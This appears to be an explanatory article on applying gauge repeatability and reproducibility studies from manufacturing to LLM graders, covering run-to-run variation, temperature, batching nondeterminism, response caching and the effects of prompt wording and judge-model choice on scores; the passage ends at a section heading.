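# Gauge repeatability and reproducibility studies for LLM graders

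## What a gauge study measures, and how it applies to an LLM grader

A gauge repeatability and reproducibility (R&R) study is an experiment that manufacturers run on their measuring equipment. Several people each measure the same parts several times, and an analyst works out how much of the spread in the readings comes from the parts and how much from the measuring. Factories need to know this because they use the readings to decide whether to scrap parts, accept shipments or adjust machines.

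A large language model (LLM) can serve as a measuring device when developers use it to score another model's answers, for example for accuracy or for whether they contain dangerous instructions. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) notes that such graders are now standard in safety evaluations. A pass or fail from one of them may decide whether a system goes into use. Yet the same answer can get a different score when the same grader scores it again, when someone rewords the grading instructions, or when a different model does the scoring. A gauge study measures the size of each of these changes and compares them with the real differences among the answers.

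### The factory study

The usual design comes from *Measurement Systems Analysis* (Down, Czubak and colleagues, 2010), a manual for suppliers to the American car industry. Three appraisers each measure the same ten parts three times, for ninety readings in all. The parts should cover the range that the production process turns out, and the appraisers should be people who normally use the instrument. Whoever runs the study numbers the parts where the appraisers can't see the numbers. Appraiser A measures all ten in random order, B and C do the same without seeing anyone else's readings, and the cycle then repeats in a new order. Hiding the numbers keeps appraisers from repeating a reading they remember. Randomizing the order spreads any drift, such as from a gauge warming up, across the parts.

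Down and colleagues show how ignoring measurement error can make a process worse, using the example of a precious-metal coating that should weigh 5.00 grams. Unknown to anyone, the scale's readings vary by 0.20 grams. The process is running at 4.95 grams, inside the permitted 4.90 to 5.10, but the scale shows 4.85, so the operator turns the process up by 0.15. It now runs at 5.10. The next reading happens to be 5.08, and the operator leaves the process there, further from its target than before. A developer who rewrites a chatbot's instructions because its average grade fell slightly may be making the same mistake.

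### Why variances add and standard deviations do not

The calculations in a gauge study use variance, which is the average squared distance of the readings from their mean. With a small sample, analysts divide the sum of the squared distances by one less than the number of readings. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the readings, such as grams or points.

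Each reading is a true value plus an error. Suppose that half the true values in a batch lie 3 points above the average and half lie 3 points below it, and that the error is +4 or −4 equally often for every part. A reading is then equally likely to be 7, 1, −1 or −7 points from the average. The squares of these distances are 49, 1, 1 and 49, so their mean, the variance, is 25. This is the sum of the variance of the true values, 9, and the variance of the errors, 16. The standard deviations are 3 for the true values and 4 for the errors, but the standard deviation of the readings is 5, not 7.

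The square of a sum contains the two separate squares plus twice the product of the true deviation and the error. The shortfall arises because, when the error is independent of the part, the positive and negative products average to zero. The rule depends on this independence. If a gauge read high on large parts and low on small ones, the products would not cancel and the plain sum would be wrong.

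Down and colleagues state the general relation in the same form, with the observed variance of a process equal to its actual variance plus the variance of the measurement system. Measurement error is therefore hard to notice from the overall spread of scores. Errors with half the standard deviation of the true values increase the total standard deviation by only about 12%. Measuring one part repeatedly reveals the error, because the part's true value doesn't change and any variation must come from measurement.

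### From prompt to score

In an LLM grader, a program inserts the question and the answer being graded into a template that sets out the task, the rubric (the criteria for each score), the scale and the reply format. It sends the resulting prompt to the judge model, the language model that does the scoring, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. The judge model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply may be a bare number, or several paragraphs of reasoning with a score at the end. A parser, a few lines of code that look for the number in the expected place, then extracts the score. If the reply is in a different format, the parser may find nothing or pick up the wrong number.

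The grader is the whole chain of judge model, prompt, settings and parser. Down and colleagues define a measurement system just as broadly, including the procedure, software, people and surroundings along with the gauge.

| In the factory | With an LLM grader |
|---|---|
| Part | Case: one answer or transcript |
| Trial | Run: one repeated call to the same grader on the same case |
| Appraiser | Judge model and wording of the prompt |
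| Reference value from a better instrument | Score agreed by human experts |

The appraiser has two counterparts in an LLM grader, the judge model and the prompt wording, because a person with a gauge supplies both the judgement and the way of working. In a grader, either can be changed without changing the other. A study that covers both has every judge model score every case under every wording. With ten cases, three judge models, three wordings and three runs, this takes 270 calls, compared with ninety readings in the factory design.

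Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers in applied linguistics, counts two prompts as wordings of the same prompt if they convey the same rubric, scale and descriptors and differ only in matters irrelevant to the quality being graded, such as the order of the descriptors or the role assigned to the model. A version that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Loose paraphrases inflate the measured error, while near-identical ones hide it. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data.

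In some respects an LLM grader is easier to study than a micrometer. Text does not wear or bend when measured, so the analyst can repeat a reading as often as the budget allows. Blinding the grader to its earlier scores is also easy, provided that each call is separate and the prompt leaves those scores out. Randomizing the order of readings is still worthwhile, because the company that hosts a judge model can change the model or its servers partway through a study.

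### Repeatability, reproducibility and bias

In an invented example, experts agree that an answer deserves a 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. A grader scores it five times, with nothing changed between calls, and returns 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. Repeatability is the variation among these runs, here a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Despite the name, a larger figure means the grader is less consistent.

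Someone then rewords the prompt but keeps the same rubric and scale. The five new scores average 3.4, compared with 4.0 for the first five. A different judge model, given the original wording, averages 2.4. Reproducibility is the variation in scores that appears when the judge model or prompt wording changes but the case stays the same.

Bias is the systematic gap between a grader's average score and the correct one. On this case the first grader has a bias of about +1. More runs would estimate its average more precisely but would not move that average towards 3, and a grader that returned 4 every time would have perfect repeatability and the same bias. A gauge study does not require anyone to know the correct scores, so it is easier to run but cannot detect bias. To measure bias, Down and colleagues compare the average reading with a reference value, which stands in for a true value they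 regard as unknowable. For an LLM grader, the reference is usually the judgement of human experts, whose scores also vary.

A single case can't show whether the second judge model scores lower in general or only on this answer. The latter would be an interaction, meaning that a change of judge model or wording moves some cases' scores more than others. Practice differs on whether reproducibility includes it. *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), part of the documentation for the statistics program JMP, includes both the general differences between operators and their interaction with the parts. The simpler of the manual's methods, which works from averages and ranges, leaves the interaction out. The wider definition suits graders better, because a constant correction can fix the scores of a judge model that marks everything half a point low, but not those of one that puts the answers in a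 different order.

A single case also can't show whether 0.7 points is a lot, because that depends on how much scores differ between cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, now dated OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored the same responses to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the score variance, and variation within questions for the other 44.7%. With the same judge models, the within-question share would shrink if the responses varied more in quality and grow if they were all of similar quality. For the same reason, Down and colleagues insist that the ten parts represent real production whenever the analyst compares measurement error with the spread of the parts in the study.

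### The button and the printed number

Down and colleagues acknowledge that reproducibility may be negligible for some instruments, such as a device that gives a number when someone pushes a button. An LLM grader looks like such a device. An engineer starts a script and receives a score. The engineer doesn't position anything by hand or read a dial, so the score doesn't depend on which engineer started the script.

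With an LLM grader, the skill and habits that vary among appraisers affect the scores earlier, when someone chooses a judge model and writes a prompt. Another team grading the same answers for the same quality would make different choices, and its scores would differ too. The manual's definition of reproducibility covers this case. For automated systems where the operator is not a major source of variation, Down and colleagues define it as the variation between systems or between conditions of measurement.

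Rerunning one judge model with the same prompt cannot show how much scores vary between judge models or wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains this in terms of school testing, with the response as the examinee, the rubric as the test and the judge model as the scorer. With one judge model and one phrasing, there is no variance among scorers, so no statistic computed from the scores can isolate the scorer's effect on them. Kishore simulated scores for 120 short texts from three simulated judge models, with four wordings and five runs of each combination. Runs of the same combination agreed almost perfectly, at .91 to .94 on an index where 1 is complete agreement. But the reliability of a single score was only .74 once differences among judge models and wordings counted as error. A judge model that consistently overrates an answer does so in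 every run, so the runs agree despite the error. Kishore chose the variances used to generate the data, so the gap between these figures illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate its size for any real model.

An LLM grader can also give different results for the same input. Tamba argues that controlling the temperature setting is not enough to make a grader reproducible, and describes the opposite assumption as widespread. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a judge model rank sets of ten candidate solutions, then sent byte-identical requests the next day. The two days' rankings agreed at 0.78, below the minimum of 0.99 that Zhu and Zhang had set in advance. They consider their task a worst case because the candidates were so close in quality, and candidates that differ more should give steadier results. Still, the rankings changed even though the requests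 were identical, a closer match than a factory can guarantee between two measurements of the same part.

### The manual, and what LLM research has taken from it

A work group sanctioned by the supplier quality task force of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors wrote the manual under the auspices of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG). The first edition appeared in October 1990, and the fourth, by Down and colleagues, in June 2010. A supplier needs its customer's approval to use a method outside the manual. The manual is the source of the familiar guideline that measurement error under 10% is generally acceptable and error over 30% is not.

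Researchers on LLM graders have only recently begun to cite it. Zhu and Zhang cited it in September 2026 and borrowed from industrial inspection the principle of measuring an instrument's noise before setting any threshold on it. They searched for earlier work applying that principle to an LLM evaluation threshold and found none. A month later, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, adapted the manual's division of variance to items, judge models and deliberate changes such as swapping the order of two answers. They used it to compute a risk score for each verdict, which is not what a gauge study produces. *Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) does include a gauge study, but the instrument is a model that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face.

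Most similar work on LLM scores uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variance of scores among several sources at once and predicts how reliable other study designs would be. The method suits LLM grading because having several raters mark the same essays, as examiners have long done, resembles it more closely than gauging pistons does, and because the theory can treat judge models and wordings as separate sources without adjustment. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, teaches the theory. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) draw on it to diagnose instability in the labels that LLMs assign to texts in business research. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses a closely related calculation to separate differences among texts from differences among the companies whose models score them. *Where Does the Noise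 Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026) applies the theory to LLMs' answers instead of their scores, to study why an LLM recommends a brand on one occasion and not on the next.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) comes closest to a full gauge study of LLM graders. Every judge model scores every essay repeatedly, just as every appraiser measures every part repeatedly in a gauge study, but the paper takes its methods and vocabulary from educational measurement. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that applies the manual's whole procedure to an LLM grader and reports a %GRR, the standard deviation of the measurement error as a percentage of the total standard deviation.

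## Repeatability: the same grader scoring the same case again

An LLM grader can give identical text different scores on two runs. Some of this variation comes from randomness that the software adds on purpose. The rest comes from rounding in the arithmetic and from changes the hosting company makes to its servers.

### Chance in the choice of words

A judge model computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. The software divides each logit by the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Suppose that at temperature 1, a grader about to write its score has a 20% chance of writing 3, a 60% chance of writing 4 and a 20% chance of writing 5. The standard deviation of its scores across runs is then 0.63 points. At temperature 0.5, the software in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to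 1, so the grader writes 4 in 82% of runs and the standard deviation falls to 0.43. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so every run returns 4.

Many graders write out their reasoning before the score, and each word of that reasoning is sampled, just as the score is. One run may start with an answer's strengths and another with a mistake in it, and what follows builds on that start. The score probabilities at the end of a single run therefore don't show how much scores will vary between runs.

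In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge model's scores varied more at higher temperatures. The model scored 30 responses, representing three levels of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation among a response's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

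### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

The 0.07 left at temperature zero comes from rounding instead. Computers store the numbers in these calculations to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the differences in rounding to batch size. To save time, a server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the number of requests affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up long sums, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one customer's reply therefore depends on how busy the server is with other customers. The paper rejects the common explanation that a GPU works on many parts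 of a sum at once and adds them in whatever order they finish. The operations that normally produce an LLM's output don't depend on which part finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives exactly the same result.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies all matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, which are routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

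Rounding can change a token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 predictions from a small model with inputs processed one at a time and in batches of 32. The most likely token changed in 62 of them, or 0.19%, and in all 62 the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Nothing changed when the inputs were processed one at a time twice.

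A rate of 0.19% hardly matters to a grader that replies with a bare number, unless two scores are almost equally likely. But rounding is much more likely to change a long reply somewhere. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model write out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed between the two batch sizes, before the extra training they propose as a remedy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same effect in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Rounding is therefore more likely to affect the score when a grader reasons at length, although not every change of wording will change the score.

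### Changes behind a fixed model name

The model name in a grader's settings can stay the same while the company changes the model or the servers that run it. Zhu and Zhang report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, a model's ID fixes its weights, the numbers learned in training, but changes to the servers can still cause "minor differences in observable behavior". If the name has no date, the weights can change too, because the company can point the name to a newer model. These changes matter more for runs weeks apart than for runs minutes apart, so a gauge study that takes one afternoon will probably miss them.

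### How far repeated scores differ

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026) also reports an intraclass correlation for its 50 runs, which were scored from 1 to 10 at temperature 1. This is the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences among the responses, so it would be 1 if every run gave the same scores. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which leaves 42% and 23% of the variance as noise. The paper's figure of 44.7% for both judge models together is higher than either, so it can't be an average of the two and probably also includes differences between the two responses to each question, or between the judge models.

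Repeated scores of one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way. The average scores of the two responses to a question differed by only 0.19 points with one judge model and 0.36 with the other.

The judge models also compared the two responses directly, again 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of these verdicts went against the majority for their question. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. When runs were drawn at random from the 50 and put to a majority vote, it took about 3 votes to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable of the 29 questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%. These percentages measure agreement with the grader's own majority verdict, which may still be wrong.

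These comparisons were a hard test because both responses to each question were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The order of the two responses also varied at random from run to run. A judge model that favours the first response will change its verdict when the order changes, so some of the 13.6% isn't poor repeatability in the strict sense. This doesn't affect the scores of single responses.

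In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judge models three times each with identical settings. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. The table gives agreement among runs as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Accuracy is agreement with human labels on the summaries, with the consistent and inconsistent groups weighted equally.

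| Judge model | Agreement among runs: summaries | Agreement among runs: conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judge models reached 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found about the same agreement. This is expected because extra runs measure a grader's consistency more precisely but don't improve it.

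Agreement also depended on which quality was being graded. When the judge models scored summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy, but all three models were inconsistent on fluency. This may be partly an effect of the coefficient, because if nearly all the summaries are fluent, their scores hardly differ and a few stray points make up much of the variance.

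### What temperature zero removes and what it leaves

Setting the temperature to zero removes variation from random sampling, but not from rounding or server changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, this setting cut the share of verdicts that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to the servers. If the order of the responses also varied in these runs, that would explain part of it.

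In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five judge models score a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Temperature 0 removed almost all the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and clearly reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It had little effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at 0 than at 1. Lau suggests that the models' architecture or their way of choosing tokens may explain these differences. But each company also runs its own servers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the models from those of the servers.

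Lau also found that replies sometimes did not follow the required format, which caused parsing errors and invalid scores. Since the parser is part of the grader, these errors count as variation between runs.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a different result for Haiku. Four Gemini and Claude judge models gave verdicts at temperature zero, all through one cloud platform. A Haiku model was the steadiest, with variation of 0.13% in its verdicts on an item, while Sonnet 4.5 was the least steady at 5 to 10%. The two studies used different tasks and servers, and this one collected verdicts while the other collected fractional scores. Repeatability seems to depend on the particular grader and task, and a developer can't infer it from the judge model's name.

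Perfect repeatability at temperature zero can mislead. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) ran three small judge models on their own machines and had them pick the best of five answers 100 times. At temperature zero, each model made the same choices every time. At higher temperatures, the reliability coefficient was between 0.42 and 0.80. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the result at zero "fixed randomness", because the repeated reply is still only one of those the model could have given. For example, a grader that would give a score of 3 with probability 0.40, 4 with probability 0.35 and 5 with probability 0.25 has an average score of 3.85. At temperature zero it returns 3 every time, so more runs would not reveal the difference of 0.85.

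Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling makes a grader less accurate. Their evidence is weak, since accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, no more than one standard deviation among ordinary runs. They have a better case for repeated runs, because with sampling on, the majority of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run.

### Zhu and Zhang's audit

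Zhu and Zhang (September 2026) wanted to find out whether a judge model can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right, not to study repeatability. They first required their graders to pass checks with thresholds set in advance. Both campaigns failed at this stage, so they never tested their original question. The campaigns made 52,988 request attempts in all, but the main results rest on only 31 groups of solutions in one campaign and 100 repeated requests in the other.

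In the campaign with 31 groups, a judge model at temperature zero gave the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. When the judge scored the same solutions again, the median change in a probability was 0.0067, well within the permitted 0.03. Zhu and Zhang also tested whether the order of the four solutions held, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.40, below the required 0.90.

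The ranking could be unstable even when the probabilities were stable, because the solutions were nearly tied. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong. The two closest probabilities in a group typically differed by 3 parts in 10 billion, so a change of 0.0067 could easily reverse their order. Averaging more runs would not have solved the problem, because it reduces noise but can't create a difference between equally good solutions. In a simulation with up to 500 samples per reading, or 748,000 calls in total, the ranking missed its threshold in all 500 attempts.

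In the other campaign, the next-day replay, a judge model ranked ten solutions, and only 78 of 100 rankings were unchanged, short of the required 99. To check whether an overnight server change was the likely cause, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Rankings from the same day agreed at a median rate of 0.805, and rankings from different days at 0.800. Over five further days, the rates were 0.815 and 0.810. Waiting a day therefore added almost nothing to the variation already present within a day, at least on the days they sampled.

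Other providers did not do much better. With the same 100 requests, median same-day agreement was 0.879 for a DeepSeek model, 0.850 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 0.775 for a Qwen model and 0.740 for a Mistral model. Some providers attach a code called a system fingerprint to each reply to identify the setup that produced it. DeepSeek's code stayed constant even though its rankings changed. OpenAI's took 19 values in one day, and rankings with matching codes agreed slightly less often than rankings with different ones.

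Finally, Zhu and Zhang tested a model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. While the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the rankings in valid replies agreed. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%, about as low as on the commercial services. This supports Thinking Machines Lab in one respect, since load alone made the rankings vary. But batch-invariant kernels should have prevented that variation and did not in this setup. The test covered one model on one type of GPU, and Zhu and Zhang don't claim that batching explains the variation on commercial servers.

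They also stress that their choice of tasks produced the near ties. In a later test, each set instead had one correct solution and nine with a planted mistake. Across five ranges of error size, the judge model ranked the correct solution above a flawed one in 76% to 99% of comparisons. This rate varied mostly because the ranges contained different types of mistake. For four of the five types, larger errors were no easier to detect.

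### Stable scores, verdicts and rankings

A grader's measured repeatability depends on which of its outputs the analyst compares. In the next-day replay, 78% of the full rankings matched, but the top-ranked solution was the same in 95% of cases, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept their order. Full rankings matched less often because ten solutions form 45 pairs, and a change in the order of any one pair means the rankings no longer match. The 95% figure applies to a developer who only needs the best of ten answers, and the 78% figure to one who uses the whole ranking. Zhu and Zhang advise choosing the measure before seeing the results, based on how it will be used.

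When grading uses a pass mark, scores can also be stable while verdicts are not, or the reverse. Suppose the pass mark is 7 and a grader's scores for one answer average 6.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the answer passes in about 31% of runs. Another answer, whose scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, almost never passes even though its scores vary more.

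Rankings can likewise stay accurate when scores are noisy, if the cases are far enough apart. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, scores for a single response varied by about a point at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the true levels of sycophancy was about 0.88 at all three temperatures tested. Averaging over five runs and the wide spacing of the levels both helped.

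### When repeated runs are independent

Runs measure repeatability only if each is a fresh measurement under the conditions in which the grader will be used. Runs that share a seed, the number that starts the random draws, all repeat the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling but not the arithmetic, so these runs miss most of the variation that users will see. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that when several cases share a prompt, each verdict depends on the other cases, so repeating a case alongside different ones is not the same measurement.

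A grader can score more consistently in a test on an idle machine than it will on a busy server. Prompt length also matters. In one model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, batching changed the gap between the top two logits in more than half of predictions with 256-token text, but in none with 512-token text. A study whose cases are all the same length could therefore find perfect repeatability that doesn't hold at other lengths.

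Caching is a more serious problem. Some companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that passes them on to the model's provider and may store the replies. If an identical request arrives later, the gateway returns the stored reply without calling the judge model again. Anand (2026) planned three runs for every judgement in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmark size, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies. The variance among runs therefore came out as zero, as if the judge models were perfectly consistent.

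Anand discovered this because the logs included an identifier for each response. A new reply normally has a new identifier, even if its text matches an earlier reply, whereas a stored copy repeats the old identifier. The remedy is to turn off response caching for the study and check the identifiers. Adding a random string to each prompt would also get past the cache, but the requests would no longer be identical, and the string might affect the scores.

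## Reproducibility: changing the prompt wording or the judge model

The two main parts of a grader's reproducibility are the variation from prompt wording and the variation from the judge model. An analyst can measure each separately by changing only the wording or only the judge model.

### Severity and reordering

Suppose that three judge models score four answers, each so many times that repeatability no longer affects the averages:

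| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Judge model B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Judge model C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Judge B scores every answer half a point lower than judge A. Judge C has the same average as A but puts answer 1 above answer 2 and answer 3 above answer 4, which is an interaction between judge models and cases. Prompt wordings can differ in the same two ways. One may lower every score slightly, while another may change the scores of only certain answers, such as those that hedge.

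A grader's severity shifts all its scores by the same amount. This matters when someone compares a score with a pass mark or with another grader's score, but not when a single grader scores everything and only the ranking counts. An interaction causes errors in both situations. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on rotating judge models, derives that adding cases doesn't reduce the effect of severity, because averaging doesn't remove a shift present in every score.

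The effect of a wording can also depend on the judge model. If a new wording raises judge A's scores and lowers judge B's, it is neither strict nor lenient in general, and a prompt tuned on A may not suit B.

### Which wordings are admissible

Small wording changes can fail Kishore's test, which requires the rubric, scale and criteria to stay fixed but allows a different output format. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote the safety policies that judge models apply to records of AI agents' actions. Three annotators checked each rewrite on six points: the strength of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default rule and the implied threshold. Changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" passes, as does moving the exceptions to the front. Changing "must not" to "should avoid" fails because it weakens the obligation. Changing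 the default from "unsafe" to "safe" also fails because it can change the verdict when the evidence is borderline.

If one prompt asks for a score for accuracy and another adds clarity as a criterion, an accurate but muddled answer may deserve a 5 under the first and a 3 under the second. Neither score is wrong, so counting the gap as wording variation would overstate the grader's error. Some additions are harder to judge. For example, experts may disagree about whether "penalize unsupported claims" is already part of a rubric for accuracy. If they do, it is safer to leave that version of the prompt out.

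Asking for reasoning before the score leaves the rubric, scale and criteria unchanged, but it changes how the judge model arrives at a score and can affect repeatability. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which turning on a model's thinking mode increased the variation between calls. Mixing reasoning and non-reasoning prompts in a study therefore confounds the effect of phrasing with the effect of reasoning. It is cleaner to ask for reasoning in every prompt or in none, or to treat reasoning as a separate factor.

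Changing a 5-point scale to a 10-point one changes more than the prompt's wording. A rubric that describes five levels needs five new descriptions, and the middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, which a grader limited to whole numbers can't give. Converting the scores to a common range afterwards does not always make them comparable. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judge models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, allowed fractions, and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 1. Scores from different scales agreed well on fairly objective tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less well on the quality of summaries and chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models ran at temperature 1.

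Rewording a prompt can also make a consistent judge model look inconsistent if it reverses the question. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its benchmark was withdrawn partly because one prompt asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate. The benchmark counted a judge model as inconsistent when it answered both wordings correctly. The apparent rate of changed verdicts was almost the same for every judge model, which suggested that the prompts were at fault.

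### Two claims about a score of 4.2

How much of the variation counts as error depends on what the developer claims. Suppose three judge models grade a system over enough runs and cases to make other noise negligible, and their average scores are 3.9, 4.2 and 4.5. The panel's average is 4.2.

In the claim "This panel scores the system at 4.2", the judge models are a fixed factor. The three models are the whole instrument, so anyone repeating the measurement would use the same three. Their differences in severity are not error, because they would recur and the average would again be 4.2.

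The claim "Any competent judge model would score the system at 4.2" treats the judge models as a random factor, a sample from a larger population, so the standard deviation of 0.3 among them now counts as error. If the averages of competent judge models follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for one more model is about 4.2 plus or minus 1.5. The range is this wide because three models give a very uncertain estimate of the spread. On a 5-point scale, it excludes only scores below about 2.7. Even the average over all competent judge models has a 95% margin of about 0.75 either way.

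| Source of variation | "This panel scores the system at 4.2" | "Any competent judge model would" |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Error | Error |
| Wordings, if any admissible wording would do | Error | Error |
| Severity of the judge models | Not error | Error |
| Interaction of judge models with cases | Not error | Error |

In Kishore's simulated data, a ranking based on four prompt wordings, three judge models and one run has a reliability of .93 if the judge models are treated as a random sample of possible judges, and .98 if they are treated as fixed. Both figures come from the same scores. The .98 applies only to rankings made with those three models, so it no longer applies once a company upgrades one of them.

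Wording can also be treated as fixed if a developer claims only that one particular prompt produces a certain score. But readers usually want to know about the quality of the answers, and another team could have phrased the prompt differently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* therefore proposes measuring the variation across several phrasings but reporting the reliability of a single phrasing, since a grader in use normally has only one.

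Treating judge models as a random factor also assumes that they are independent draws. They are not, because models from one company share training data and methods. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped 25 judge models by the company that trained them, the standard errors of their averages grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6.

### How much rewording changes scores

*JudgeSense* contains 880 items in four tasks. Each judge model judges each item twice under each of two wordings, such as "How coherent is the following text?" and "Score this text's coherence". Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract the agreement between repeats of the same prompt from the agreement between wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating in 99.8% of repeats but only 79.2% of comparisons between wordings, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. The averages exclude a judge model's result on any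 task where its repeats agreed less than 90% of the time.

| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

With the judge models grouped by company, only the losses for coherence and accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful. Much of the loss for coherence comes from the number of levels on the rating scale. When they reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point on the rating scale.

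The loss on coherence depended heavily on the judge model. It was 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 33.2 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone did not predict the loss among three Qwen models of the same generation.

These figures don't separate severity from interaction, because a changed rating counts the same whether the new wording is stricter on every summary or only on some. They also depend on the wordings being equivalent. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both prompts in a pair call for the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question, but no independent reader compared their meanings. The prompts, which are short and printed in full, look equivalent.

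Weng and colleagues used annotators, which gives them stronger evidence that their rewrites were equivalent. With four small judge models, equivalent rewrites of a safety policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical prompts. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no increase over that rate. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed far more verdicts than rewording did, between 32% and 71%, nearly all from unsafe to safe. This gap conflicts with the paper's claim that judge models react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Ambiguous cases made up half of the main sample but only about 10% of the benchmark it came from, so rewording would probably change fewer verdicts on an ordinary mix of cases.

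### How much the judge model changes scores

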